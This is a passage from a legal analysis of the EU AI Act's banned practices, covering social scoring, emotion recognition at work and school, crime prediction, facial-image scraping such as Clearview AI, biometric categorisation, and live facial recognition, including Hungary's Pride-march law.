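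Even without the disputed and unrelated fields, the system could treat an applicant disproportionately. Suppose another applicant, Ben, once paid his rent nine days late, and the system deducts 30 points for it. Late payment is plainly relevant, so an authority would have to decide whether rejecting him was disproportionate. The company could say that it had ten applicants for one flat and had to refuse nine of them. That is a good defence for a landlord with a single flat, but a weaker one if the same score keeps Ben out of most rented housing in the city.

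### Gaps in the wording

If the screening firm had chosen the points by hand instead of training a model, Ana's rejection might have fallen outside the ban. Many scores use simple statistics or fixed rules, which may not meet the Act's requirement that an AI system infer its outputs. The boundary is uncertain, and *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) examines an entire credit-scoring workflow to see whether it meets that requirement.

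Older methods can also do serious harm. In 1970 France's health ministry designed GAMIN, a statistical system that identified children at risk from data including their parents' occupations. These children could be compulsorily referred to special education, and the system flagged poorer families more often. Genicot recounts that criticism of GAMIN helped bring about a 1978 French law that restricted automated decisions and later influenced the GDPR. Article 5(1)(c) might not cover the same system today, although the GDPR could.

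The ban generally does not cover scores for companies and other organisations. The European Commission makes an exception for scores that combine assessments of individuals, such as all of a firm's employees, and directly affect those individuals. A score may also fall outside the ban if it is only a minor factor in a human decision. A score still plays an important role if a human reviewer nearly always follows it, even if the deployer added the reviewer to avoid the ban.

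Genicot regards the lack of exceptions as the ban's main advantage over the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. The advantage is real, but the ban is not absolute, since a company can still argue that its treatment of people is justified and proportionate. CAIDP Europe, a digital policy organisation, urged the Dutch data protection authority to keep the ban unambiguous and free of loopholes, which would be hard with terms like "justified" and "proportionate". Respondents to a Dutch consultation also warned that transparency alone cannot guarantee fewer unfair outcomes, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks feedback on AI social scoring prohibition*.

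### What a machine-checkable version leaves undecided

*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) translates the ban into deontic logic, a formal logic of duties and prohibitions, so that software can reason with it. The paper's rule quotes the final Act but uses conditions from the Commission's 2021 draft. It applies only when public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use the system to evaluate trustworthiness. Software following this rule would not treat Ana's rejection as a breach, because the letting company is private.

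With those two conditions replaced by the ones in the final text, the rule looks like this:

S(x) ∧ (U(x) ∨ D(x)) → O(P(x))

Here x is an AI system. S(x) means that x scores people over time based on their behaviour or characteristics. U(x) means that the score leads, or may lead, to bad treatment in an unrelated context, and D(x) means that the score leads, or may lead, to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or", so either U or D is enough. If the left side is true, it ought to be the case (O) that the system is prohibited (P).

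The software can apply such rules reliably. In a test case for the first three bans, Lawniczak and Benzmüller derived the expected conclusion with an automated prover. When they left out some of the facts, another tool found a counterexample, showing that the conclusion no longer followed.

But the rule treats U and D as basic facts that a person has to enter as true or false. For Ana's food deliveries, most lawyers would probably enter U as true, and the software would then derive the prohibition. For her credit score, the lawyers would disagree about what to enter, and the software cannot settle the disagreement. It also cannot work out how long "a certain period" is or how much influence a score needs, because the rule treats each question as part of a single condition.

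Lawniczak and Benzmüller suggest using fuzzy logic for the Act's vague terms, though they have not yet tested it on the Act. Fuzzy logic lets a statement be partly true, on a scale from 0 to 1. A lawyer could then give the statement "lending and renting are unrelated" a value of 0.4. Someone would still have to justify the 0.4 and decide how high the value must be before the ban applies.

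## Emotion recognition at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Unlike the ban on social scoring, this ban doesn't depend on what anyone does with the result, so an employer that measures its staff's moods breaches it even if the scores are ignored.

Recital 44 gives two reasons for the ban: doubts about the science, and the power of employers and schools over workers and students. The two reasons support different answers to the main dispute about the ban's wording, which is whether it covers software that reads emotions from text.

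### Does the ban require biometric data?

Article 3(39) of the Act defines an "emotion recognition system", and the list of high-risk systems uses that term. The ban in Article 5(1)(f) refers only to AI systems "to infer emotions". In section 7 of its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban largely in line with the definition.

| | Definition in Article 3(39) | Wording of the ban | Commission's reading of the ban |
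|---|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Identifies or infers | Infers | Identifies or infers |
| What it looks for | Emotions or intentions | Emotions | Emotions, and apparently intentions |
| What it works from | Biometric data | Not specified | Biometric data |

The Commission reads the ban as covering only systems that use biometric data, to keep it consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. This reasoning has some merit, because without that limit, software that guesses moods from emails would be unlawful in an office but would not count as emotion recognition under those other rules.

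But lawmakers left a defined term out of the ban, and a court could decide that they did so on purpose. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026) points out that, on the Commission's reading, similar judgements about a person's mind can fall under different parts of the Act depending on whether the system uses biometric signals or language.

The reasons for the ban do not settle whether it covers written text. Recital 44's concern that people express emotions differently across cultures applies most obviously to faces and voices, but the imbalance of power is the same whether an employer analyses an employee's voice or her emails.

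California has taken the broader approach. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026. The law bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict employees' emotional states. Santiago's *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (2026) reports that these tools include systems that collect employees' communications as well as their biometrics, so the law appears to cover software that infers moods from emails. Its penalties of up to $500 per violation are much lower than the EU's.

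### What counts as biometric data

The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data obtained by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission includes voice, gait, eye movements, heartbeat, brain activity and the way a person types. On the Commission's reading, an employer that infers frustration from the rhythm of an employee's keystrokes breaches the ban, but one that infers it from the words she typed does not.

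The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on age estimation, data are biometric under the GDPR only if they can be used to identify someone. Many systems that detect moods can work with data that cannot identify anyone, so they would escape the ban if the GDPR's definition applied.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* criticises the Commission for overlooking recital 14, under which the AI Act's concept of biometric data should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR's. The criticism is fair, but the Commission probably has the better argument, because lawmakers left the GDPR's identification requirement out of the article itself and a recital cannot add it.

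Data protection law can restrict emotion recognition even when the data are not biometric. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and stressed that employees are in a subordinate position.

### Emotions, intentions and physical states

According to the Commission, an employer cannot avoid the ban by calling anger an "attitude". The ban does not cover software that detects physical states such as pain or fatigue, or software that merely records a visible expression or gesture.

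| What the software reports | Does it infer an emotion? |
|---|---|
| A news presenter smiled at the camera nine times | No |
| A news presenter is happy | Yes |
| An employee raised his voice | No |
| An employee is angry with customers | Yes |
| A pilot is tired | No |
| An employee is bored | Yes |

The distinction between an expression and an emotion is clearer in theory than in practice. A broadcaster that counts its presenters' smiles presumably wants them to seem cheerful. If the software reports only the count and a manager concludes that a presenter is unhappy, the manager has made the inference. The article covers only inferences by AI systems. The Commission says the ban applies once expressions "are used for" inferring emotions, but does not say whether that includes inferences by a manager.

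It is less clear whether attention counts as an emotion. The Commission says that a school may not use emotion recognition to infer its students' interest and attention, and the Bundesnetzagentur lists a system that monitors students' or teachers' attention as an example of a banned system. But recital 18 does not include attention in its list of emotions. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the Commission classes a camera that detects when a driver "loses focus" as measuring a physical state, though its examples are drowsiness and sudden illness. A bored student and a sleepy driver may look much the same on camera, so a school that claims to measure only tiredness would need to show that its software measures nothing else.

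Intentions are the other unclear category. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of software that studies employees' faces in meetings to detect who intends to resign. The ban does not mention intentions, but the Dutch data protection authority reads it as covering them, and the Commission uses the phrase "emotions or intentions" when it explains the ban. If the software first estimates how unhappy people are, the ban applies whether or not it covers intentions. If the software estimates the probability of resigning directly from faces, a company can reasonably argue that the ban doesn't apply.

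### Workers, applicants, students and customers

The ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and self-employed people as well as employees. It applies "from recruitment to dismissal", according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The Commission includes job applicants, though they are not yet at a workplace in the ordinary sense, because an employer already has power over them and because the Act's other employment rules cover hiring. The Commission also applies the ban to video calls, so a company may not monitor the emotional tone of a team that works partly from home, even to prevent conflicts.

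In the ban, "education" covers public and private institutions, students of any age, admissions, and online and classroom teaching. The Commission considers the ability to award a certificate a key feature of an educational institution. The ban does not apply when someone chooses to use a language app that infers her emotions, but a university breaches it by requiring students to use the same app.

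In its guidelines, the Commission accepts emotion recognition for some kinds of training. A call centre may use it to help an employee practise if the personnel department does not see the results and they do not affect the employee's job. Drama students and trainee teachers may use it in role-play if it cannot affect their marks. The article itself has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, so a company that relies on the training exception has only the guidelines to support it.

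The ban does not cover customers, even in someone else's workplace. A supermarket may use cameras to look for customers who seem about to commit a robbery, but it may not track whether its cashiers look happy. The Future of Privacy Forum finds the Commission's guidelines superficial on systems that record both groups. Paragraph 270 goes somewhat further, covering cameras that look for aggression in a football crowd and also record the security staff. The Commission considers such a system lawful under Article 5 because its main aim is not to assess the staff. The operator must still try to avoid screening them and ensure that any screening does not disadvantage them.

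### The medical and safety exceptions

The European Commission interprets both exceptions narrowly. Use must be strictly necessary and limited in time and scale, and there must be no less intrusive alternative. Employers cannot justify the use by their own "needs" or reuse the data for anything else. The Commission suggests a written expert opinion on the particular use as a safeguard.

A system for therapeutic use must be a medical device with a CE mark, which shows that it meets EU product rules. The Commission also accepts systems that help autistic employees or students understand other people's emotions, and systems that improve accessibility for blind or deaf people.

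The Commission says that an employer may not use AI to detect burnout or depression. This is surprising, because depression is an illness and detecting it seems to fall under the exception for medical reasons. The Commission does not fully explain its position, but states it alongside its rule against monitoring stress and general well-being. The concern may be that an employer would learn about an illness the employee had not disclosed. An employer that used a certified device under a doctor's control would have a fair case for the exception.

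"Safety" means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud does not qualify. An employer may measure stress or poor concentration when these create a specific danger, for example when someone operates dangerous machinery or handles hazardous chemicals. The employer may not then use the readings in a performance review. A member state could go further and forbid employers to use emotion recognition even for medical reasons.

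### A call centre that analyses both sides of a call

Suppose a call centre in the EU buys software that records each call, transcribes it and gives the supervisor four scores.

| Score | Under Article 5(1)(f), as the Commission reads it |
|---|---|
| Caller's anger, from tone of voice | Allowed |
| Agent's anger, from tone of voice | Banned |
| Agent's friendliness, from the transcript | Allowed |
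| Agent's performance, from how angry callers sound | Probably allowed |

The customer score makes the system high-risk. The Commission's draft guidelines of 2026 classify software that measures customers' satisfaction from their voices as high-risk, even if it does so only for statistics. The call centre could not argue that the software picks up its agents by accident, because it reports a score for each of them.

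The third score avoids the ban because it uses only words, although Annex III separately lists systems that evaluate workers. If "friendliness" also draws on pitch or volume, the system uses biometric data and the ban may apply. The fourth score infers only customers' emotions, but agents may lose pay because of it. The ban does not depend on who bears the consequences, so it offers agents little help.

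Workers may be unable to tell which of these scores their employer uses. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 700 workers in British call centres, which are outside the EU. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents had their voices constantly recorded, and this typically included sentiment analysis. Union representatives said the resulting scores could change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%.

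Developers and managers typically told these workers that the software analysed only the technical content of calls, but many of the representatives suspected that tone mattered too. In the EU, the software's legality could depend on whether it analyses tone, and an authority would have to inspect it to find out. Some authorities have begun to look at banned practices. Denmark's agency for digital government, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections.

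### A driver-fatigue camera and an exam monitor

A camera in a lorry monitors the driver's eyelids and posture and sounds an alarm if he seems to be falling asleep. The cab is a workplace and the camera uses biometric data, but the ban does not apply because fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion. The haulage company therefore does not need the safety exception. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, such a camera is not a high-risk emotion recognition system either.

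The company does need the exception if it adds anger detection to prevent aggressive driving. It might qualify, because preventing crashes protects life, but it would have to show that a less intrusive measure, such as monitoring speed and braking, would not work as well. The company would breach the ban if it sent the anger readings to the manager who decides on bonuses. The ban would not stop it from sending that manager the fatigue readings, though data protection law might.

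An exam-monitoring tool that tracks a student's gaze to check whether she is reading from hidden notes is also outside the ban, because it does not infer an emotion. If the university switches on a function that detects anxiety, it breaches the ban, and the safety exception does not apply because cheating does not endanger anyone's life or health.

The ban applies less clearly to a "suspicion score". Suppose the exam tool learns from videos of students caught cheating and produces a single number from each student's face, voice and movements. The university would say that the number predicts cheating, not an emotion. An authority would have to examine how the tool works, because a score that relies on signs of nervousness is close to an inference about anxiety. Even a tool that tracks only gaze is likely to be high-risk, because Annex III also lists systems that monitor students for prohibited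 behaviour during tests.

### Can software read emotions at all?

The Commission supports its doubts about the technology with *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues. They examined the common view that each emotion has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger. They found that people scowl in only about 30% of cases when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration.

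A made-up example shows the effect on accuracy. Suppose an employee is angry in 50 of 1,000 video clips and scowls in 15 of those (30%). She also scowls in 38 of the other 950 clips (4%) because she is concentrating. Software that reported every scowl as anger would raise 53 alarms, 38 of them false, and would miss 35 of the 50 clips in which she was angry.

Commercial software has also often misidentified the expressions themselves. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers for facial affect recognition* (Dupré et al., 2020) tested eight products on 937 videos of six basic emotions. The products chose the right emotion in 48% to 62% of cases, which was well above the 17% or so expected from random guessing but below the accuracy of human observers. They were less accurate on spontaneous expressions, which an employer would mostly be analysing, than on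 posed ones.

There is also evidence of racial bias. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services. One, Face++, rated Black players as about twice as angry as white players on average, and a difference remained when players smiled to the same degree. In the British call centres, union representatives suspected that sentiment analysis was sensitive to accents and could disadvantage neurodiverse workers. These are concerns, not measured error rates, but they are consistent with some workers' reports of unexplained drops in their scores.

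These tests of commercial products are old for such a fast-changing technology, and current models may well recognise expressions much better. Better recognition would not resolve the objection from Barrett and her colleagues, because researchers often score such software against the emotion an actor was told to show, or the one other people saw in a face. A system can match those labels every time and still be wrong about what someone feels. Combining face, voice, words and context might make systems better at identifying feelings, but a developer would need independent evidence of what people felt to prove it.

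In a related criticism, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that developers who claim to detect emotions use oversimplified categories and wrongly assume that these are the same in every culture. The Commission repeated its own doubts about reliability in its draft guidelines of May 2026.

### Would a reliable system be acceptable?

Article 5(1)(f) bans these systems regardless of their accuracy, although lawmakers could have set a minimum accuracy or required a review once the technology improved. This suggests that unreliability was not the only reason for the ban.

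Unreliability as a reason for the ban also fits poorly with the exceptions for medical and safety uses. A system that cannot tell whether a worker is angry seems a bad choice for protecting people from dangerous machinery. Certification and expert review may be able to establish whether a particular medical or safety system works, but the same checks could then establish whether a system for managers works.

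The argument from privacy and power explains the ban better. An employee often has good reason to hide resentment of a manager or fear of losing her job, and she usually cannot refuse monitoring without risking that job. On this argument, a more accurate system is more harmful because it exposes more of what she wants to keep private. The same applies to a student who depends on a teacher's marks.

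Emotion recognition systems differ from human managers largely in scale, which is one answer to the objection that managers have always read their employees' moods and nobody proposes to ban that. Pannini and Benassi describe how supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls, whereas AI can analyse all of them. An employee can recover more easily from one bad afternoon with a supervisor than from a permanent record of her tone of voice.

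A better objection to a ban is that strict rules might protect workers well enough. Workers in the British call centres seemed less negative about sentiment analysis where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. This suggests that they object partly to secret scoring that they cannot appeal, a problem that a law could address without a ban. But a right of appeal does not restore privacy, because the employer has already analysed the worker's emotions by the time she appeals.

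The argument from power counts against the Commission's reading of the ban, under which employers may not analyse a worker's voice for emotion but may analyse a year of her private messages to colleagues. If the aim is to keep employers out of their workers' emotional lives, it is hard to see why the two should be treated differently.

### Why the same tool is only high-risk in a shop or at a border

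Emotion recognition is high-risk in most places outside work and education. The argument from power is a reasonable explanation for shops, because a customer can usually leave and the shop does not control her income or qualifications. This explanation assumes she knows about the cameras. Since 2 August 2026, deployers have had to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. A shop that uses the technology to manipulate or exploit customers can still breach points (a) and (b).

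Neither reason for the ban explains why it leaves out border control. A traveller cannot walk away from a border officer, and an officer's decision can matter more to an asylum seeker than a manager's does to an employee. Travellers also come from many cultures, which makes the recital's doubts about accuracy especially serious. The same applies to policing. The Commission's draft guidelines class a body-worn camera that flags an "aggressive posture" as high-risk rather than prohibited, although a false alarm could lead an officer to use force.

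Politics better explains why the ban covers only work and education. Parliament gave up on including police and border control during the negotiations, and campaigners still want lawmakers to extend the ban to migration. Governments can argue that detecting aggression or deception protects the public, but that argument works only if the software is reliable. For now, a border authority may use emotion recognition cameras on travellers, subject to other laws, but not on its own officers, because the ban covers workplaces.

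## Face databases, biometric sorting, crime prediction and live facial recognition

The other four bans from 2024 mostly concern policing and surveillance. Each forbids only part of a wider practice, and a single term or list determines how much. The examples in the table come from the European Commission's guidelines.

| Ban | Deciding term | An example inside | An example just outside |
|---|---|---|---|
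| Crime prediction, point (d) | "Solely" | Predicting terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, car and marital status | Predicting which parts of a city will have burglaries |
| Face databases, point (e) | "Untargeted" | Collecting all the faces a program can find on social media | Searching for images of one particular criminal |
| Biometric sorting, point (g) | A closed list of traits | Guessing users' political views from their photos | Choosing an advertisement by a passer-by's age |
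| Live identification, point (h) | "Real-time" | Police scanning everyone who enters a concert | Police searching the concert footage afterwards for an offender |

### Crime prediction: "solely"

Point (d) applies when an AI system uses only profiling or a person's traits and characteristics to assess the risk that they will commit a criminal offence. Recital 42 lists nationality, number of children and level of debt among such characteristics. The recital's reason for the ban is that authorities should judge people on what they have actually done.

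A police force breaches the ban if it scores every resident for the risk of burglary using age, debts and address. Adding another piece of data can take the system outside the ban only if the addition is "real, substantial and meaningful", according to the European Commission's guidelines. The safest additions are verifiable facts about the person that relate directly to a crime. In one of the guidelines' examples, police already suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they used dark web chat groups to discuss buying weapons. An AI system may then help officers assess the suspects by combining their cars' movements with predictions about places.

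Article 5(1)(d) exempts tools that support a human assessment "already based" on such facts, so the suspicion should come before the score. The rule is less clear if the burglary tool adds each resident's old arrests to their debts and address. An arrest is easy to verify, but it may have nothing to do with burglary. A sensible check would be to remove the arrests and see how much the scores change. If they barely change, the prediction is still based on the profile.

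The Commission is more lenient towards courts and prisons. It accepts a tool that helps a judge decide whether to detain an accused person before trial, even if the tool's training data include income and employment status, because the judge's decision also rests on facts about a crime. But the exemption refers to a person's "involvement" in a criminal activity, while a detention tool predicts what the accused will do next, so a defendant could argue that facts about one offence are not evidence of a future one.

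Predictions about places fall outside the ban because they do not assess individuals. The ban does apply if a system uses a neighbourhood's risk score to profile someone who lives there, unless the system also relies on other substantial facts. It does not protect residents who face more police checks simply because their street scored highly.

Point (d) also does not cover predictions about companies or about administrative offences, such as minor traffic violations. A government cannot avoid the ban by relabelling a crime as an administrative offence, because EU courts consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty as well as how national law classifies the offence. The ban covers private companies when they act for the police or when the law requires them to assess customers for specific crimes, as banks must for money laundering. It generally does not cover a company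 that looks for financial irregularities to protect its own money.

### Scraping faces: "untargeted"

Point (e) bans AI systems that build or enlarge a facial recognition database by scraping faces indiscriminately from CCTV footage or the internet. Scraping means using software to copy material automatically from websites or other sources. The European Commission compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner, because it takes in as much as it can. Scraping can still be untargeted if it respects websites' opt-out signals. People who post a photograph of themselves online have not agreed to appear in such a database by doing so.

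Targeted scraping looks for a specific person or a group defined in advance, such as trafficking victims whose pictures appear in online advertisements. The Commission does not say how large the group may be, but it says that a company breaches the ban if it scrapes one group after another and ends up with much the same database as untargeted scraping would produce.

In a reverse image search, someone uploads a photograph and the system looks for the same face online. The Commission also treats this as targeted, which is reasonable if the system searches the internet afresh for each photograph. But a service that answers within seconds probably relies on an index of faces it built beforehand, and the ban is meant to prevent building such an index.

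Several neighbouring practices are lawful under point (e):

- scraping voices or other biometric data instead of faces;
- collecting faces to train a model that generates pictures of fictitious people;
- scraping without any AI, even if the result is a facial recognition database;
- keeping a database from before 2 February 2025 without using untargeted AI scraping to expand it.

Data protection law still applies to face databases. In the Commission's view, no legal basis in that law could justify untargeted scraping for a facial recognition database, so the practice was unlawful before the AI Act. Article 5 adds a higher maximum fine and a rule against supplying the scraping tools.

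### Clearview AI

The guidelines' main example of a banned face database closely resembles that of the American company Clearview AI, though the guidelines do not name the company. In the example, a scraper collects faces from social media, along with the web address and sometimes the person's name and location. The system turns each face into a mathematical representation, so a customer can upload a stranger's picture and find matches. Clearview sells mainly to law enforcement and says it has collected more than 60 billion images, according to Briefly's *Clearview AI faces criminal heat for ignoring EU data fines*.

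Fortune (2021) reported that activists, including the Austrian group noyb and the British group Privacy International, filed complaints against Clearview in France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the United Kingdom on 27 May 2021. Clearview claimed at the time that it did not operate in the EU.

The regulators mostly sided with the activists. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Austria's authority found the practice illegal in 2023 but imposed no fine. PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* puts the total at about €100 million. Clearview has not paid, according to noyb. It has no establishment in the EU, which makes the fines hard to collect.

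The British case has centred on whether the regulator had power over Clearview. UK data protection law reaches a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the country. The regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to delete data about UK residents. A tribunal overturned the decision in 2023 because Clearview served only foreign law enforcement. A higher tribunal sided with the regulator in October 2025 and, as Foo and Marchandon of Reuters reported, sent the case back.

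Clearview then went to the Court of Appeal, which scheduled a hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. The company argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour and warns that a deletion order could end its business, as Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. Privacy International replies that working for foreign police does not exempt a company, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026).

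Clearview's argument about monitoring has some merit, since a single match identifies a face but does not track the person. But a customer who receives all of a person's pictures, with links to their sources, can learn a good deal about that person's life. Repeated searches would come closer still to monitoring.

On 28 October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its executives. The GDPR lets member states create criminal penalties for some breaches, and CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* explains that Austria has done so in section 63 of its Data Protection Act. If convicted, the executives could go to prison, so they might find the case harder to ignore than an unpaid company fine.

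Article 5 may not work better against Clearview than the GDPR has. If Clearview scrapes Europeans' faces but serves only American police, it may be outside the AI Act, because it neither supplies a system in the EU nor produces output that people use there. The GDPR can still apply because of the people in the pictures. The ban also does not cover images Clearview collected before February 2025. A European police force that only searched the database could argue that it was not using a system to create or expand a database.

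### Biometric sorting: the closed list

Point (g) applies to systems that use biometric data to sort people individually in order to infer their race, their political, religious or philosophical views, whether they belong to a trade union, or their sexual orientation or sex life. It does not mention age, gender, disability or health. Sorting people by an unlisted trait that the GDPR treats as sensitive, such as health, is high-risk rather than prohibited.

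The ban can apply even if the inference is wrong. The European Commission's examples include a system that "claims to be capable" of deducing people's race from their voices, and another that claims to deduce their religion from their faces. A seller is therefore unlikely to avoid the ban by showing that its product does not work.

The Commission draws a much finer distinction between race and skin colour. It says that a system that sorts people by skin colour is lawful under point (g). That makes sense when a hospital sorts images to diagnose skin cancer, but less so when a nightclub uses skin colour to decide whom to admit. An authority could argue that the nightclub is using skin colour to infer race, which the ban's wording covers, and the nightclub would probably be breaking discrimination law anyway.

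The ban also does not cover sorting people by clothes and accessories, because these are not biometric data. A camera system that detects headscarves or crosses would probably identify religion more accurately than one that analyses faces, but only the facial analysis breaches Article 5(1)(g).

The Act does not treat a commercial filter as a biometric categorisation system if it is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons, so the ban does not apply to it. A filter that lets shoppers see how glasses would look on them can meet both conditions. Guessing users' sexual orientation from their photos to choose advertisements is not technically necessary, so a platform that does this is not exempt.

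The ban also exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets. Developers need this exception to check, for instance, whether their training data include enough people from each ethnic group. The exception ends with the words "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read alone, those words might let police sort people on the street by religion. The Commission seems to read them as part of the exception for datasets, and its example is police filtering images of child abuse by physical features to identify victims. That reading is safer, because the broader one would exempt police from the ban almost entirely.

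### Live identification: "real-time"

Point (h) applies only to the use of remote biometric identification systems in real time, in publicly accessible spaces, for law enforcement. It covers systems that recognise people by voice or gait as well as by face. A passport gate is outside the ban because it only checks that travellers are who they claim to be. Publicly accessible spaces include shops, stadiums and ticketed concerts, but not websites, prisons or border checkpoints.

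"Real-time" includes short delays, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a minute. In the European Commission's view, identification is no longer real-time once the person has probably left the place where the system captured their data. An officer who secretly photographs someone with a phone and immediately searches a database may therefore breach the ban.

Under this test, police could film an entire demonstration and identify the participants the next day without breaching point (h). Recital 32 gives some support for treating live and later identification differently, because live identification leaves little time to correct a mistake before officers act on it. But the recital also cites the risk that surveillance will discourage people from demonstrating. Later identification probably carries that risk too, since a protester who expects a fine is unlikely to care much whether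 the police learn her name that afternoon or the following week.

The Act regulates identification from recordings as a high-risk use, with its own authorisation rule for police. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* expected that rule to apply from around mid-2026 and argued that police could not use such systems until national law met its conditions. Lawmakers have since postponed the high-risk duties, so the rule should now apply from December 2027. Until then, the main EU limit is the Law Enforcement Directive, a data protection law that allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary.

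### The three exceptions and what police must do first

After long negotiations over police use, lawmakers allowed live identification for three purposes.

| Purpose | Example | What it does not allow |
|---|---|---|
| Finding missing people or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation | Looking for a kidnapped child whom the kidnapper is moving by car | A search with no set area or duration |
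| Preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack | Stopping a former student who plans to attack his university | Scanning a street because of general concerns about crime |
| Locating or identifying a suspect in one of 16 serious crimes, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Looking for a known drug trafficker whom police expect at a festival | Identifying a shoplifter |

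The third exception is narrow. In the festival example, police may look for the trafficker if they have his photograph and a reason to think he will be there, but they may not compare every visitor with a long watchlist in the hope of catching somebody.

Article 5(2) allows police to use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". An article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, objects that "targeted" is vague and could include people who are not formally suspects. The Commission's interpretation partly supports this. It allows police who know that a terrorist group plans an attack, but not which member will carry it out, to load the biometric data of the group's members and search for all of them.

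Before using a live facial recognition system, police must assess its effect on fundamental rights and register it, though registration can wait in an emergency. They also need permission for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*. If urgency makes it impossible to ask first, they may start without permission but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is rejected, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

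Police also need a national law that permits live identification, because the exceptions in the Act do not themselves authorise it. Without such a law, police may not use it even to find a kidnapped child. Each member state can allow all three purposes, some of them or none. It can also ban live identification by private companies.

It is unclear how many member states had passed such laws by late 2026. An earlier law on police data may not be enough. According to the Verfassungsblog article, Italy and the Netherlands had only copied the Law Enforcement Directive's general rule on sensitive data into national law, without specific rules on how police may use biometric data. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* reports that the rules are expected to differ between countries. Hungary passed a law on police facial recognition in 2025, but it goes well beyond the three exceptions.

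### Hungary's law against banned Pride marches

On 18 March 2025 Hungary's parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz, passed a law letting police ban public assemblies that showed homosexuality or gender transition to minors, including Pride marches. eucrim's *Hungary* reports that people who attended a banned event could be fined up to €500. The same legislative package let authorities use facial recognition against anyone suspected of a petty offence, including taking part in a banned march.

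Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, told Euronews (2025) that the plan was illegal and would be the "first big test" of the Act. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the effects of algorithms, pointed out that prosecuting misdemeanours is not one of the exceptions. Taking part in a march is not among the 16 crimes, and a €500 fine is far below the four-year sentence threshold.

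A Commission spokesperson said that the Hungarian law's legality depended on whether police would identify marchers in real time, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. The campaign group EDRi concludes in its *Legal analysis* that the law violates the ban on real-time identification, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) takes the same position in *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025).

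Hungary's best defence would be that police can fine marchers without identifying them live, by filming the march and matching the faces later. But a march lasts for hours, so under the guidelines a match that takes ten or twenty minutes would still count as real-time if the marcher was likely to still be there. The campaigners' case is therefore strong if the police planned to run searches during the march, and much weaker if they planned to wait until it was over.

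Hungary could also make the weaker argument that attending a banned march is an "infraction", not a crime, and that fining people for it is not law enforcement. EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* answers that calling the offence an infraction does not exempt Hungary from EU law, and the Act's definition of law enforcement also includes preventing threats to public security. The Act's national security exclusion would also be hard to apply to fining peaceful marchers.

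Even if these defences fail, point (h) bans only the use of a system, so Hungary's parliament did not breach it by passing the law. The law could still conflict with the Act, because a member state may not authorise what an EU regulation forbids. But to find that the police breached Article 5, an authority would need evidence that they had used the system.

Police banned Budapest Pride in June 2025, but an estimated quarter of a million people marched anyway. Robson (2026) writes in *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures* that officers did not intervene and that the authorities later dropped proceedings against the organisers. The march was therefore a political defeat for the ban, but it produced no ruling on facial recognition.

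The Commission was slow to act. The American digital rights group EFF complained that it had not answered a first letter from campaigners. In September 2025, before a Pride march in the city of Pécs, three organisations asked the Commission to open an infringement case, which can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice. They also wanted the Court to suspend the Hungarian rules in the meantime. In 2026 the news site TrueQueer quoted the Commission as still "assessing the reply provided by the Hungarian authorities". No infringement case over Article 5 appears to have followed.

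The fact that some of the Act's enforcement rules did not apply until August 2026 is a weak excuse for the Commission's caution, because the ban itself had applied since February 2025 and the Commission can bring an infringement case under the EU treaties. The lack of proof that police had used live identification is a better reason, though the Commission could have challenged the law without waiting for them to do so.

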